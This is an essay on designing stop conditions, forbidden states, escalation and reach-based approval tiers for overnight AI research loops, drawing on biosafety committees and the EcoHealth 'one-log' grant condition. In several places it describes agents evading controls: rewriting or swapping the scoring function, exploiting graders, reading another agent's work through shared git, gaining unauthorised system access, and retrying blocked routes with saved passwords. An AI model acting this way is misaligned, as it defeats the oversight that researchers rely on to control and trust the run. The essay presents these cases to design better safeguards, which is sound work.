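# Designing stop conditions, forbidden states and escalation rules for autonomous AI research loops

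## Overnight research loops and the rules that govern them

A research loop is an AI agent that repeatedly proposes an experiment, runs it and uses the result to choose the next one. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is ordinary software that runs the model's commands, keeps its records and can refuse or end its actions. During 2026 many researchers began leaving such loops to run overnight, unattended. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what must halt the run, which conditions the loop must never bring about and when it must call a person.

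People who work with dangerous things have written rules like these for decades. Universities have committees that review experiments on pathogens, clinical trials have boards that can recommend ending them early, and chemical plants have switches that shut a process down whatever the control computer is doing. These methods are a natural starting point, but an AI agent, unlike a virus or a boiler, writes new code as it runs and can look for ways around obstacles.

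### How autoresearch works

The best-known research loop is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In it, an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The main files are `prepare.py`, which fetches the training text and contains the function that scores a model; `train.py`, which contains the model and its training procedure; and `program.md`, which contains the agent's instructions in plain English.

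The agent reads the instructions, edits `train.py`, records the edit in git (a program that tracks versions of files), trains the model for five minutes and reads the score. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text that it has not trained on, so lower is better. If the score drops, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the previous version. It then repeats the process. Karpathy put the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 while the owner sleeps. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, in which the agent found 20 improvements. Those changes also made a larger model train 11% faster.

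Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that Google and Microsoft have used for years. He replied that autoresearch is "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code", with access to the internet. This difference matters to anyone writing the rules, because an agent that writes arbitrary code can do whatever the computer and its network connection permit, while a tuning program that picks numbers from a fixed range is limited to that range.

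### The instruction file, rule by rule

Karpathy lets the agent change anything in `train.py` but forbids it to touch `prepare.py`, because an agent that rewrote the scoring function there could lower the score without improving the model. The ban is only a sentence in a text file, and *karpathy/autoresearch*, a published set of notes on the code, points out that nothing technical stops the agent from altering the scoring function or deleting the time limit. The notes conclude that the prompt is enough, "at least for this setup and using claude". That conclusion is fair for one loop that worked, but it gives little reason to trust a different model on a different task.

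Two rules limit how long a run can take. The first is a five-minute limit written into the code. `train.py` reads a constant of 300 seconds from `prepare.py` and leaves its training loop once that much training time has passed. However, this check is in `train.py`, the one file the agent may edit. The limit also excludes start-up and compilation, and a codebase guide titled *Autoresearch* shows that the loop completes its first ten steps regardless of the time elapsed, so a program that hangs early or a model with very slow steps can overrun. To cover those cases, Karpathy instructs the agent to kill any run that passes ten minutes and count it as a failure. No code enforces this second rule, and an agent waiting for a command to finish may be unable to track the time unless the coding tool has its own timeout.

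Karpathy asks the agent to use its judgement when a run crashes. It should fix a simple bug and try again, or log a crash and move on if the idea itself is broken. `train.py` also has a hard-coded check that aborts the run when the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, rises above 100 or stops being a number.

Once the loop has begun, the agent must not pause to ask whether to continue, because the human may be asleep and "expects you to continue working indefinitely until you are manually stopped". The file limits each experiment but sets no end to the loop, so Kahn is wrong to write that it tells the agent when to stop looping and report. Karpathy also suggests that users "disable all permissions" when they launch the agent. He presumably means the prompts in which coding agents ask for approval before running a command, since an agent with literally no permissions could not do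 anything. Turning those prompts off removes the last routine opportunity for a person to step in.

The order to continue forever makes practical sense because agents tend to quit early. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), 65.6% of runs on AutoLab, a set of long research and engineering tasks, ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. Agents stopped soon after handing in work, and those that had improved recently were more likely to stop than those that had stalled. So an agent's own sense of being finished is a poor stopping rule. Other remedies still allow the agent to stop. The instructions in *EnvOpt* (2026) also tell the agent that no human is watching and that it must not ask for confirmation, but they let it finish when it runs out of ideas or reaches its spending budget. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) lets the agent request a stop, which the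 harness grants only if the agent has either met its target or completed at least six experiments and varied at least four distinct aspects of the design.

Turning Karpathy's requests into enforced limits takes fairly little work. *1GC-7RC* (2026) uses the same file layout but gives each run a locked copy of `prepare.py`, and a separate watchdog process ends the agent's session at a fixed time, with 30 seconds' grace. In *RSIGym* (2026), the services that the agent calls check its remaining budget before they act and stop any training in progress once the money is gone. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn describes a research run whose safeguards were carefully written but not enforced. He found afterwards that "every named boundary could be crossed without stopping the run."

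### Stop conditions, forbidden states and escalation

A *stop condition* is a measurable test that ends or pauses the run when met. A *forbidden state* is a condition of the system or the world that the run must never reach, whatever action leads there. *Escalation* means passing a decision from the agent to a named person or body. A loop needs all three, but Karpathy's file doesn't clearly distinguish them.

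Suppose the agent tries 30 changes in a row and none lowers the score. A stop condition such as "pause after 30 experiments without improvement" handles this case. Every experiment was permitted and harmless, so no forbidden state has occurred, and there is no need to wake anyone at 3 a.m. when a counter can trigger the pause.

If the scoring function no longer matches the approved copy, a stop condition based on the score will not fire, because a corrupted scoring function can produce excellent scores. The agent might have edited `prepare.py`, or it might have written code in `train.py` that replaces the function in memory while the program runs. A rule against editing `prepare.py` covers only the first case, whereas a forbidden state covers both because it prohibits the mismatch however it arose. Escalation alone would come too late, after the agent had already built further experiments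 on a false result.

Escalation is for cases that a number cannot settle. Suppose a single edit lowers the score ten times as much as any earlier edit. The agent may have found something important, or text from the test set may have leaked into the training data. A threshold can detect the drop but cannot identify its cause, so someone has to read the edit.

Brief human guidance may improve a research loop's results even when nothing has gone wrong. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, used autoresearch to train a small model on examples of better and worse answers, with and without a person guiding the agent at chosen moments. *Karpathy's autoresearch, 50 DPO experiments, 300 human judges* reports that participants preferred the unattended loop's models to the original in about 52% of comparisons, which is within statistical noise. About five minutes of guidance,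 which only asked the agent to review earlier attempts and propose something new, led to two training recipes that won 66% and 60% of comparisons. This is one small study of quality rather than safety, but it suggests that telling an agent never to ask for human input can lead to worse results.

*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a guardrail, which is any constraint in code on what the agent may do, and an oversight policy, which specifies where a human must intervene. How these rules interact is much less clear. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that researchers measure whether agents stop in time and whether they act outside their scope, but never both in the same study.

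### How common and how large the loops are

Nobody appears to count research loops, so their number has to be guessed from indirect evidence. Users had copied Karpathy's repository 12,439 times by June 2026, according to a project index's entry for *autoresearch*, but many of those copies have probably never been run. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) covers 24 runnable systems, mostly for AI and machine learning.

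Runs vary widely in size. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, told followers that autoresearch had run 37 experiments overnight and produced a 19% gain. In a larger study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Blockchain News reports that the study used nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 over five days, ran for 800 cumulative hours and cost $18,000. R&D World describes a test in which each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use and open access to the web. At OpenAI, by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday. The Rundown AI, which discusses these figures, cautions that they measure running time, not useful research.

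Physical laboratories are fewer and slower. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots at Berkeley's A-Lab that mix, bake and scan materials past midnight, using each result to guide the next experiment. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and an alert wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed to check the cameras. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) reports an eight-hour experiment at 60 °C with 96 reaction wells and 19 robotic stages, run on plans that researchers had approved. In biomedicine, the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal", according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026).

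Stopping an agent also works differently when it controls physical equipment. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) has an emergency stop that revokes the agent's authority and refuses new submissions, but it does not interrupt a sample injection that the instrument has already begun. Stopping a robot abruptly may leave it holding a hot flask, while killing a training program leaves a half-trained model on a disk.

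### Three older practices

A biosafety committee protects laboratory staff, the public and the environment from biological hazards. In the United States, this is usually an Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC), which includes scientists and at least two members from outside the institution. Before an experiment begins, the committee reviews a written description of it and can reject the experiment or attach conditions. The decision often takes weeks.

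A data monitoring committee protects the patients in a clinical trial and the trial's chance of giving a trustworthy answer. Its members are mostly physicians and statisticians who are independent of the trial. They examine the accumulating results at planned intervals, often months apart, and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, makes the final decision.

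An interlock is a device or program, separate from the controller, that protects people and equipment by blocking or stopping operation when a condition is met. Engineers choose the trip point at the design stage and set it some way short of the dangerous value. If the pressure in a vessel passes that point, the interlock acts within seconds or less, without waiting for anyone to decide.

None of these speeds suits an overnight loop well. It makes a new choice every five minutes, which is far too often for a committee to review, and many of its possible mistakes are errors of judgement that a pressure gauge would not detect.

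### Why no list of hazards is complete

All of these rules depend on someone anticipating what they need to cover. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), several agents worked on the same problem in separate folders, and one read another's unfinished solution through the git database the folders shared, a channel the designers had not intended to create. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with much stricter containment, including no network access by default and a separate sandbox for grading. Its developers saw no attempt to escape, but two of the scoring programs the operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. The consequences can extend well beyond the experiment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts how a misconfigured test environment let Claude models gain unauthorised access to real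 computer systems.

Adding each new incident to the list helps with that incident but does little about the next one, because the agent can write programs that nobody has seen before. A catch-all rule, such as "halt if anything unexpected happens", is too broad. Experiments are meant to find unexpected things, so the loop would spend the night in false stops (halts when nothing was wrong).

Older safety practices partly address dangers that nobody foresaw. A biosafety committee approves only the work that the researcher described, so a substantial departure needs a new approval even if nobody foresaw the danger it poses. Members of a data monitoring committee can react to a pattern in the data that the protocol does not mention. An interlock responds to high pressure even if its designers never imagined the cause. How well these methods work depends on how much the hazard changes its behaviour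 in response to the rule, and an AI agent, unlike a boiler, might rewrite its own controls.

### An example run

These ideas can be tested on a single modest run, in which an agent built like autoresearch works for eight hours overnight and completes 96 five-minute experiments. Those five minutes have to include start-up and scoring. An autoresearch cycle sometimes takes seven minutes, and at that pace only 68 experiments would fit. Computing costs $40 an hour, or about $3.33 per experiment, and the researcher has capped spending at $400.

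The full night costs $320, so the cap leaves $80, enough for two more hours of computing. The one researcher on call is probably asleep, so if the cap were the only limit, a loop that failed to finish on time, or one that began producing worthless results in the first hour, could run until the tenth hour before anything stopped it.

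## Approving the run before it starts: the biosafety committee's method

The spending cap in that example is one line of a *run plan*, the document that sets out a run's purpose, scope, limits, stop conditions and contacts. Someone other than the researcher should approve the plan before the agent starts. Biologists have nearly 50 years' experience with this kind of advance review. In the United States, they follow rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds most public biomedical research. The current *NIH Guidelines*, dated April 2024, cover work with recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, genetic material that scientists have spliced together or manufactured.

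### From registration to approval

The principal investigator, who leads the project, first files a registration with the biosafety committee. For a typical experiment, the registration lists the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the organism that will receive it and the carrier that will deliver it. It also lists any foreign protein the organism is meant to produce and the containment the laboratory will use.

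The investigator then makes an initial risk assessment, starting from the organism's *risk group*. Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be preventable or treatable, and group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually isn't.

A *biosafety level* describes the laboratory, whereas a risk group describes the organism. Level 1 calls for basic good practice. Level 4, where researchers handle Ebola virus, has the strictest combination of procedures, equipment and building design. The two numbers often match, but the planned work can change the level. Dengue virus, for example, is in risk group 2, and researchers may grow it in cell culture at level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with it. The Guidelines state that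 "Risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process."

The committee checks the investigator's assessment, sets the biosafety level, attaches any conditions and votes. It also reviews approved work periodically to see whether the laboratory is following the conditions. Each experiment falls into one of six categories, which determine whether anyone else has to agree.

| Who must agree before the work starts | Example |
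|---|---|
| The NIH Director and the committee | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control |
| NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee | Making genes for toxins as potent as botulinum toxin |
| The committee, plus any other regulators | Transferring genes into human participants |
| The committee | Inserting genes into a pathogen from groups 2 to 4 |
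| Nobody, but the investigator notifies the committee on starting | Creating genetically modified mice that need only level 1 |
| Nobody, because the work is exempt | Buying genetically modified mice |

NIH must also publish any proposal in the top row for at least 15 days of public comment. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) says that researchers who cannot tell which row applies should register the experiment anyway. This is a sensible default because an unnecessary registration takes an hour or two of paperwork, while a missing one could leave a dangerous experiment unreviewed.

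### What one committee decided

On 6 May 2026, the biosafety committee for NIH's own laboratories on its main campus considered 25 research proposals and amendments in three hours, or about seven minutes each, although assigned reviewers had presumably read them beforehand. It approved 24 and postponed one, according to the published minutes (NIH, 2026).

One laboratory asked to work with a family of viruses that includes Rift Valley fever virus. The committee set containment separately for each virus, requiring level 3 for most of the cell work (level 4 at one high-containment site) and level 2 for a weakened strain. It allowed animal experiments with only one of the viruses, so the laboratory has to submit an amendment before it infects animals with any of the others. Members also objected to a line in the registration that would have allowed storage in "any fridge or freezer", and told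 the laboratory to name the exact places.

The postponed proposal concerned a modified line of human cancer cells. Nobody thought it especially dangerous, but the reviewers could not tell whether the laboratory already had the modified cells or planned to make them, or why the form mentioned a retrovirus. The committee therefore sent it back for a better description.

Another decision is harder to defend. A laboratory proposed to produce proteins from many different viruses in many kinds of cell, without specifying the cells or limiting how many proteins it would combine. One reviewer objected that this amounted to "blanket approval", and the minutes record that the risk was hard to assess without more detail. The committee approved the proposal unanimously, as written. Members may have relied on the fact that no infectious virus could result, but it is unclear why vagueness was a reason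 to postpone the cancer study and not this one.

Inconsistency between institutions may be a bigger problem. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed practitioners about possible reforms. One respondent described "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" among institutions, and another worried about administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals. These are individual complaints and don't show how common bad reviews are. But outsiders can now look for weak decisions, because NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025. Publishing the minutes doesn't correct those decisions.

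The harm that the reviews prevent is also difficult to measure. NIH's campus recorded 24 research-related incidents in March 2026, mostly involving sharp instruments or animals, and apparently only one involved recombinant DNA. That could be because the committee had already removed the worst risks, or because sharp instruments and animals were always the main danger.

### The August 2026 draft policy

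NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. The comment period closed on 19 October and NIH had not issued a final version by the end of November, so the 2024 rules still apply. A final policy would take effect six months after publication.

The draft adds naturally occurring pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that spread disease) to the genetically modified material that the Guidelines already cover, but it drops plants. An institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards, including work funded by others.

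The draft also reduces the six categories to three tiers. NIH and the committee would both have to approve the riskiest or least understood work, such as experiments with agents too new to have a recommended containment level. The full committee would approve most other work with dangerous pathogens or genetic modification. One member or a small group could approve listed low-risk work and minor amendments on the committee's behalf, and could refer anything doubtful to the full committee.

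This last tier addresses a long-standing complaint about paperwork for harmless experiments. The current Guidelines do not permit such delegated review (NIH, 2026), but the campus committee already does something close to it in practice. Before the May meeting, its biosafety officer had given preliminary approval to 13 registrations and more than 30 amendments, and the members confirmed all of them without comment. ABSA International wanted NIH to go further and let some low-risk work proceed on registration alone. For a few experiments, however, the draft would add a step. A laboratory creating modified mice at level 1 can currently start as soon as it notifies the committee, but under the draft it would have to wait for a delegate's approval.

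Each committee would need at least five members, still including at least two outsiders who represent the surrounding community. Members could not help review a project they take part in or have a financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions. At the May meeting, a member abstained from the vote on their own Zika virus project.

An approval would last at most three years, after which the investigator would have to register the work again. During that time, the laboratory would need approval from the committee or its delegate before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment.

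This rule on changes, which also covers dangers nobody foresaw, is the most useful part of the method for research loops. But its protection depends on how narrowly the committee described the approved work, because hardly anything counts as a change if the description covers almost everything.

Karpathy's instruction file has this weakness because it lets the agent change anything in `train.py`. The run plan can strictly limit what the run can access and still let the agent choose which ideas to try, since restricting it to an approved list would defeat the purpose of the loop.

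### Tiers for research loops

"Reach" here means the network connections, credentials, money, physical equipment and model training available to a run. Reach is a better basis for tiers than an estimate of how dangerous the model is, because a reviewer can inspect the run's permissions before it starts. Biosafety risk groups draw on long experience with known diseases, and a model released last month has no comparable record. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a similar shift in federal policy on the most dangerous biology, in which the White House replaced oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with restrictions based on the potential consequences of the research.

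A laboratory could start from the following scheme. The dollar limits are only examples.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None | Reading from named sites | Open web access, or sending data out |
| Credentials | None | One account created for the run | Any account that people or other projects use |
| Money | Up to $500 | Up to $5,000 | More than $5,000 |
| Physical equipment | None | Instruments running approved methods on harmless materials | Anything that could injure someone or release a hazardous material |
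| Model training | Small models that stay within the project | Adapting an existing model for internal tests | Any model intended for release or for running further research loops |
| Who approves | One trained reviewer from outside the project | That reviewer and the owner of each resource | A full committee, including two people from outside the organisation |

The network row applies to commands the agent runs. The harness may still need its own connection to the company that hosts the model, and the agent's code should have no access to that connection. A few permissions, such as editing the harness or deleting its logs, should not be available in any tier.

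A run belongs to the highest tier that any row assigns to it. NIH similarly suggests that reviewers assessing an organism built from several sources first consider the highest risk group among those sources. It also warns that a combination can be more dangerous than any of its parts, which is true of permissions as well. Reading from a named website and reading a folder of private patient data are each fairly safe alone, but an agent that can do both might send patient data to whoever runs the site by putting it in the web addresses it requests. The reviewer should therefore look at the permissions together and raise the tier where necessary.

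The example run, with its single graphics processor and $400 cap, fits tier 1 if the researcher downloads the training text in advance and then cuts off the network. The same experiment launched on a researcher's everyday computer, with internet access, saved passwords and no permission prompts, belongs in tier 3. This gives researchers a reason to contain their runs, because an hour spent removing unnecessary access replaces a committee meeting with a short form. It is also the best reply to complaints about paperwork. A tier 1 form can fit on a page:

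- **Purpose:** lower the test score of a small language model.
- **Model and harness:** exact versions of both.
- **Agent may change:** `train.py` only.
- **Agent may read:** the project folder and the approved training text.
- **Reach:** no network, credentials or physical equipment; $400 of computing.
- **Limits and contacts:** eight hours, the stop conditions, and the names of the researcher and the reviewer.

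Software can do part of the reviewer's job. One respondent to ABSA International's survey proposed an online form in which researchers would enter an agent's properties and receive a mandatory minimum biosafety level. This would be easier for research loops because the harness already stores most permissions as settings, which a program could read to calculate a minimum tier. A reviewer could raise that tier but not lower it. Two laboratories that entered the same settings would start from the same tier, so the quality of the review would depend less on who conducted it. The tier would still be wrong if the settings did not match the agent's actual access, as in Anthropic's misconfigured test environment, so somebody has to test the connections before the run.

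Reviewers in every tier should be independent. The researcher wants the result and so should not approve the run, but can answer questions about it, as a conflicted member can under NIH's draft. The agent may explain its request for more access but should have no part in granting it. Finding independent reviewers will be hard for a small company and nearly impossible for someone running autoresearch at home. NIH can enforce its rules by withdrawing money, whereas an organisation that adopts these tiers voluntarily has only its own managers to enforce them.

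### Changes that cancel the approval

NIH's draft relies on the investigator to notice when a change might affect safety. In a research loop the agent makes the changes, and an agent working to lower a score may be a poor judge of which ones affect safety. The run plan should therefore list changes that the harness can detect without relying on the agent's judgment.

The approval should lapse if any of these changes during the run:

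- the AI model, its version or the instructions it receives;
- the harness, including its permissions and limits;
- the scoring function or the test data;
- the source of the training data;
- the network destinations, credentials or equipment within reach;
- the spending cap or finishing time;
- the number of agents, including any that the first agent starts.

The approval remains valid after changes to the small model's design, learning rate or the rest of its training procedure, however strange they look, as long as the changes stay inside `train.py` and the approved reach.

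A new version of the AI model should be included even if it seems minor or the supplier calls it an improvement, because the reviewer's confidence rests partly on how the old version behaved. The NIH committee applied similar logic in May, when a laboratory wanted to show that it could reliably kill dangerous viruses by testing its method on the milder Hazara virus. The committee refused to accept Hazara as a stand-in for the wider class and required tests on members of the same virus family. Tests of one AI model may be even weaker evidence about its successor, which could respond differently to the same obstacle.

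An approval of this kind should last far less than three years. A reasonable limit for tier 1 is 30 days or until the next change of model, whichever comes first. Within that limit, the researcher could repeat the run every night without filing a new form.

### An idea at 3 a.m.

Suppose the example run starts at 10 p.m. By 3 a.m. the agent has finished 60 experiments, spent about $200 and stopped making progress. It decides to download a larger, publicly available language model and train the small one to imitate its predictions. This accepted technique might well lower the score, but it requires a network connection and a new source of training data, and the run plan doesn't allow either.

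The agent adds the download to `train.py` and starts the experiment. The harness blocks the connection, records the attempt and marks the experiment as refused. The approval still stands, because the run's reach has not changed. The harness then tells the agent to write a short request stating the access it needs, why, and what it would cost, and to carry on with ideas that need no extra access. About 36 experiments remain, worth $120. Nobody needs to be woken to review the request, because delaying one promising idea by a few hours does no harm.

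At 9 a.m. the reviewer reads the request. Granting the agent direct access to the download site would move the run to tier 2. The reviewer finds a narrower solution, in which a colleague downloads the larger model, checks that the file is authentic and places a read-only copy in the project folder. The run can then stay in tier 1 with an amended list of data sources. The reviewer also asks whether the larger model's training data included the test text. If it did, the small model might score well by indirectly copying the answers. A purely automatic permission check would have missed this problem because it is unrelated to network security.

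If a misconfigured firewall let the download succeed, the run would be outside its approval, and the harness should place it on *hold*, a pause in which no new action starts until an authorised person decides. The harness should also hold the run if the agent responds to a refusal by trying another route, such as a saved password or a different program with network access, because this suggests that the agent is working around the limit. A single blocked connection may be innocent, since software often tries to fetch files by itself.

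Tiers based on reach would miss a harmful project that needs no extra access. A tier 1 agent could abandon its assigned task, write malicious software in its own folder, and still pass every permission check. This is why the form includes a purpose, and why someone should inspect the results before they leave the sandbox. NIH scientists follow a similar practice with the mild viruses they use for comparison in level 4 animal laboratories. They treat such a virus as level 4 material once it enters, and they remove samples only after inactivating them. Inspecting the folder in the morning could keep the software from leaving the sandbox, though it would not stop the agent from writing it overnight.

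### Whether the method is too slow

The NIH campus committee scheduled its next meeting for 3 June, four weeks after its May meeting. A loop that completed an experiment every five minutes would run 8,064 experiments in that time. Some scientists find the process slow even for biology. A summary of a meeting between NIH and the American Society for Microbiology includes a suggestion to give local biosafety officers more power instead of requiring federal approval for certain experiments (NIH, 2026).

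A committee can approve limits that cover thousands of experiments. The NIH committee did something like this in May for a vaccine project whose registration named about 30 viruses so that the laboratory could respond quickly in an emergency. For a research loop, the committee's monthly schedule matters only when the agent needs tier 3 access, since a single reviewer can handle a tier 1 amendment the next morning.

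A second AI model could review requests within seconds at any hour. That may be acceptable for small amendments that stay within the tier, such as switching between two datasets that a person has already checked. Using it to grant more access is risky because the agent writes the request, and a persuasive but misleading explanation could fool the reviewer, particularly if both use the same underlying model and share its blind spots.

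Approving broad limits in advance works well only if most good ideas fall inside them. A researcher who finds five refused requests every morning will be tempted to ask for open web access, and a tired reviewer may agree, which would recreate the blanket approval that troubled one member of the NIH committee. The reviewer can make a better decision by checking the harness's record of refusals. If four of the five requests were for the same public data site, the reviewer can add a copy of that data to the project folder and leave the network off.

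## Wording a stop condition so that it can be applied: the one-log rule

A reviewer can easily approve a stop condition that sounds precise but that two people read differently. NIH did this in 2016 with a condition on coronavirus research. People argued for years over what it meant, which left an unusually full public record.

### What NIH wrote

In 2014 NIH awarded a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how animal diseases reach people. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do part of the laboratory work. That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. In May 2016 NIH staff suspected that EcoHealth's plans fell under the pause and gave the nonprofit 15 days to explain.

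The plans involved chimeras, which are viruses assembled from parts of more than one virus. EcoHealth replied that these were very unlikely to cause disease. It also offered to stop and inform NIH immediately if a chimera grew past certain benchmarks or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. NIH decided that the pause did not apply and made part of the offer a condition of the grant.

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024), written by NIH's parent department, quotes the condition as it stood in November 2016. If any chimera showed "enhanced virus growth greater than 1 log over the parental backbone strain", EcoHealth was under the instruction "you must stop all experiments with these viruses". It also had to send the data to two NIH officials and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The parental backbone strain is the virus that supplies most of the chimera's genome. One log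 is a factor of ten, so the condition applied when

log₁₀(growth of the chimera ÷ growth of its parent) > 1.

NIH seems to have chosen the tenfold threshold because it was customary. It told auditors that a one-log increase had been used before to trigger a second review, and NIH (2021) told Congress that it had added the term "out of an abundance of caution". Neither explanation links tenfold growth to a particular level of danger, which is acceptable because the threshold is only meant to trigger a second review.

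NIH left the condition out of the May 2017 award notice by mistake, although HHS maintains that it still applied. In June 2018 NIH restored it with different wording. EcoHealth now had to notify the two officials "immediately" if a virus grew "more than 1 log compared to wild type strains", meaning naturally occurring ones. The condition no longer included an order to stop, only a statement that further research on the virus "may require review".

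### What EcoHealth reported, and when

EcoHealth's annual report of April 2018 described an experiment in which the Wuhan laboratory infected mice with a parent virus and three chimeras. The next report, due by the end of September 2019, contained more results of this kind, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. NIH's reviewers concluded that viral growth had "possibly" exceeded one log and that EcoHealth should have told the agency immediately.

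EcoHealth disagreed with almost all of this. Its full reply is in the audit that followed, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). EcoHealth wrote that both reports described the same experiment, so NIH had known about it since April 2018 and had not objected. It also wrote that the laboratory had counted copies of the viral genome, which include dead and incomplete virus, whereas virologists normally use "growth" to mean infectious virus. It added that the chimeras were ahead only early in the experiment, with no significant difference by the end. EcoHealth said the report was late because NIH's system had locked it out after it uploaded the text in July 2019.

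The lockout is the weakest of these claims. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had started the report in July 2019, but they found no messages about technical trouble. NIH later examined the system's logs and concluded that EcoHealth had never lost access. The scientific objections are harder to dismiss, because NIH had never defined growth or said when to measure it. But these objections are all reasons for letting the work resume after a pause, and nothing in the record shows that anyone paused.

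EcoHealth was also poorly placed to stop an experiment. Its president, Peter Daszak, had assured NIH in 2016 that the Wuhan laboratory would notify him "straight away". But three Republican members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2022) argued that EcoHealth learned of the growth when the laboratory sent in its text for the annual report. Their letter is partisan, though Daszak's own description of collecting results once a year supports this point. The mouse experiment lasted two weeks, so EcoHealth could not have stopped it by relying on a yearly report.

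### What the auditors found

The Inspector General criticised both EcoHealth and NIH. EcoHealth had treated an annual report as immediate notification, which the auditors rejected. But NIH had given "limited guidance" on the condition and had never specified how, or how soon, EcoHealth should report. Department policy also required NIH to follow up on a late report within 30 days, and NIH took almost two years. NIH promised the auditors it would define "immediate notification" within 90 days of the audit's publication.

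The auditors did not judge the science, including whether the chimeras' growth was enhanced or whether the two reports described one experiment. They recorded NIH's view that neither report was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

The original laboratory notebooks might have settled the matter. NIH requested them in November 2021, and EcoHealth answered that only the Wuhan institute had copies. NIH asked again in January 2022 and still received nothing (NIH, 2022). In August it ended the institute's part of the grant (NIH, 2022). It had also found that EcoHealth's contract with the institute did not pass on the terms of the award, although federal rules apply those terms to subcontractors.

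HHS then imposed heavier sanctions. It barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023, after the institute failed to answer the case against it, and suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) lists two rounds of replies from EcoHealth and a proposed settlement, but HHS still barred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years, as the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) announced. The sanctions don't resolve the scientific dispute. HHS's 2024 suspension memorandum relied on the missing records, the late report and poor supervision as well as the suspected growth. It called NIH's conclusion "undisputed" because nobody had produced the records, even though it also described EcoHealth's letter disputing that conclusion.

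### Eight parts of a stop condition

Most of these arguments arise because the condition left something unspecified. A stop condition needs eight parts, and the one-log rule had only some of them.

| Part | 2016 wording | 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Virus growth", undefined | "Growth", undefined |
| How and how often to measure it | Missing | Missing |
| Baseline for comparison | The parent strain | "Wild type strains", unnamed |
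| Threshold | More than one log | More than one log |
| Who measures | Missing | Missing |
| What stops | All experiments with the virus | Nothing, though further work may need review |
| Who is told, and by when | Two NIH officials and the Wuhan biosafety committee, with no deadline | Two NIH officials, "immediately" |
| What happens if the measurement is missing | Missing | Missing |

The threshold was the clearest part of the rule, but whether the chimeras had passed it depended on whether "growth" meant genome copies or infectious virus, and on which day's figures counted.

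The change of baseline matters too. Suppose a laboratory builds one chimera from a natural virus and a second from the first, and each grows eight times as well as its parent. Neither breaks the 2016 rule, but the second grows 64 times as well as the natural virus and would break the 2018 rule.

EcoHealth could argue that an annual report satisfied a requirement to report "immediately." A requirement to report "within 24 hours of the measurement" would have ruled out that argument.

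NIH could also have asked in advance how certain a result had to be. The 2016 condition applied to "evidence of" enhanced growth, which suggests that a doubtful first result was enough. Stopping at a doubtful result is the better rule, because if work continues until someone confirms the result, the condition can't prevent what happens in the meantime.

Even with all eight parts, the condition would have covered only viral growth. In the late report, five of the seven mice infected with the parent virus survived for two weeks, compared with two of the eight infected with one of the chimeras. The groups were so small that chance could explain the gap. But a chimera that killed far more animals without growing tenfold would not have met the condition. NIH had also dropped EcoHealth's offer to stop if a virus grew better in human airway cells, which might have caught a danger that the growth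 threshold missed. A well-worded stop condition can make limits on the hazards it lists enforceable, but it does little about unlisted hazards, the ways of causing harm that a specification does not name.

### Rewriting "stop if the results look wrong"

Suppose the plan for the overnight example run contains the rule "stop if the results look wrong". At 1 a.m. an edit lowers the score from 0.980 to 0.955 bits per byte. The rule allows one reader to continue the run because this is the best result of the night, and another to stop it because they suspect that test text has leaked into the training data.

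"Wrong" could mean a crash, a damaged scoring function or an improvement too large to believe, and each of these needs its own condition. The implausible improvement is the hardest to word, because improvement is what the run is for. A first attempt might be "stop if the score improves by more than 0.02". The number should come from experience. If the largest confirmed gain from a single edit in earlier runs was 0.006, then 0.02 is more than three times anything the researcher has seen. (Clinical trials have more rigorous ways of setting thresholds.)

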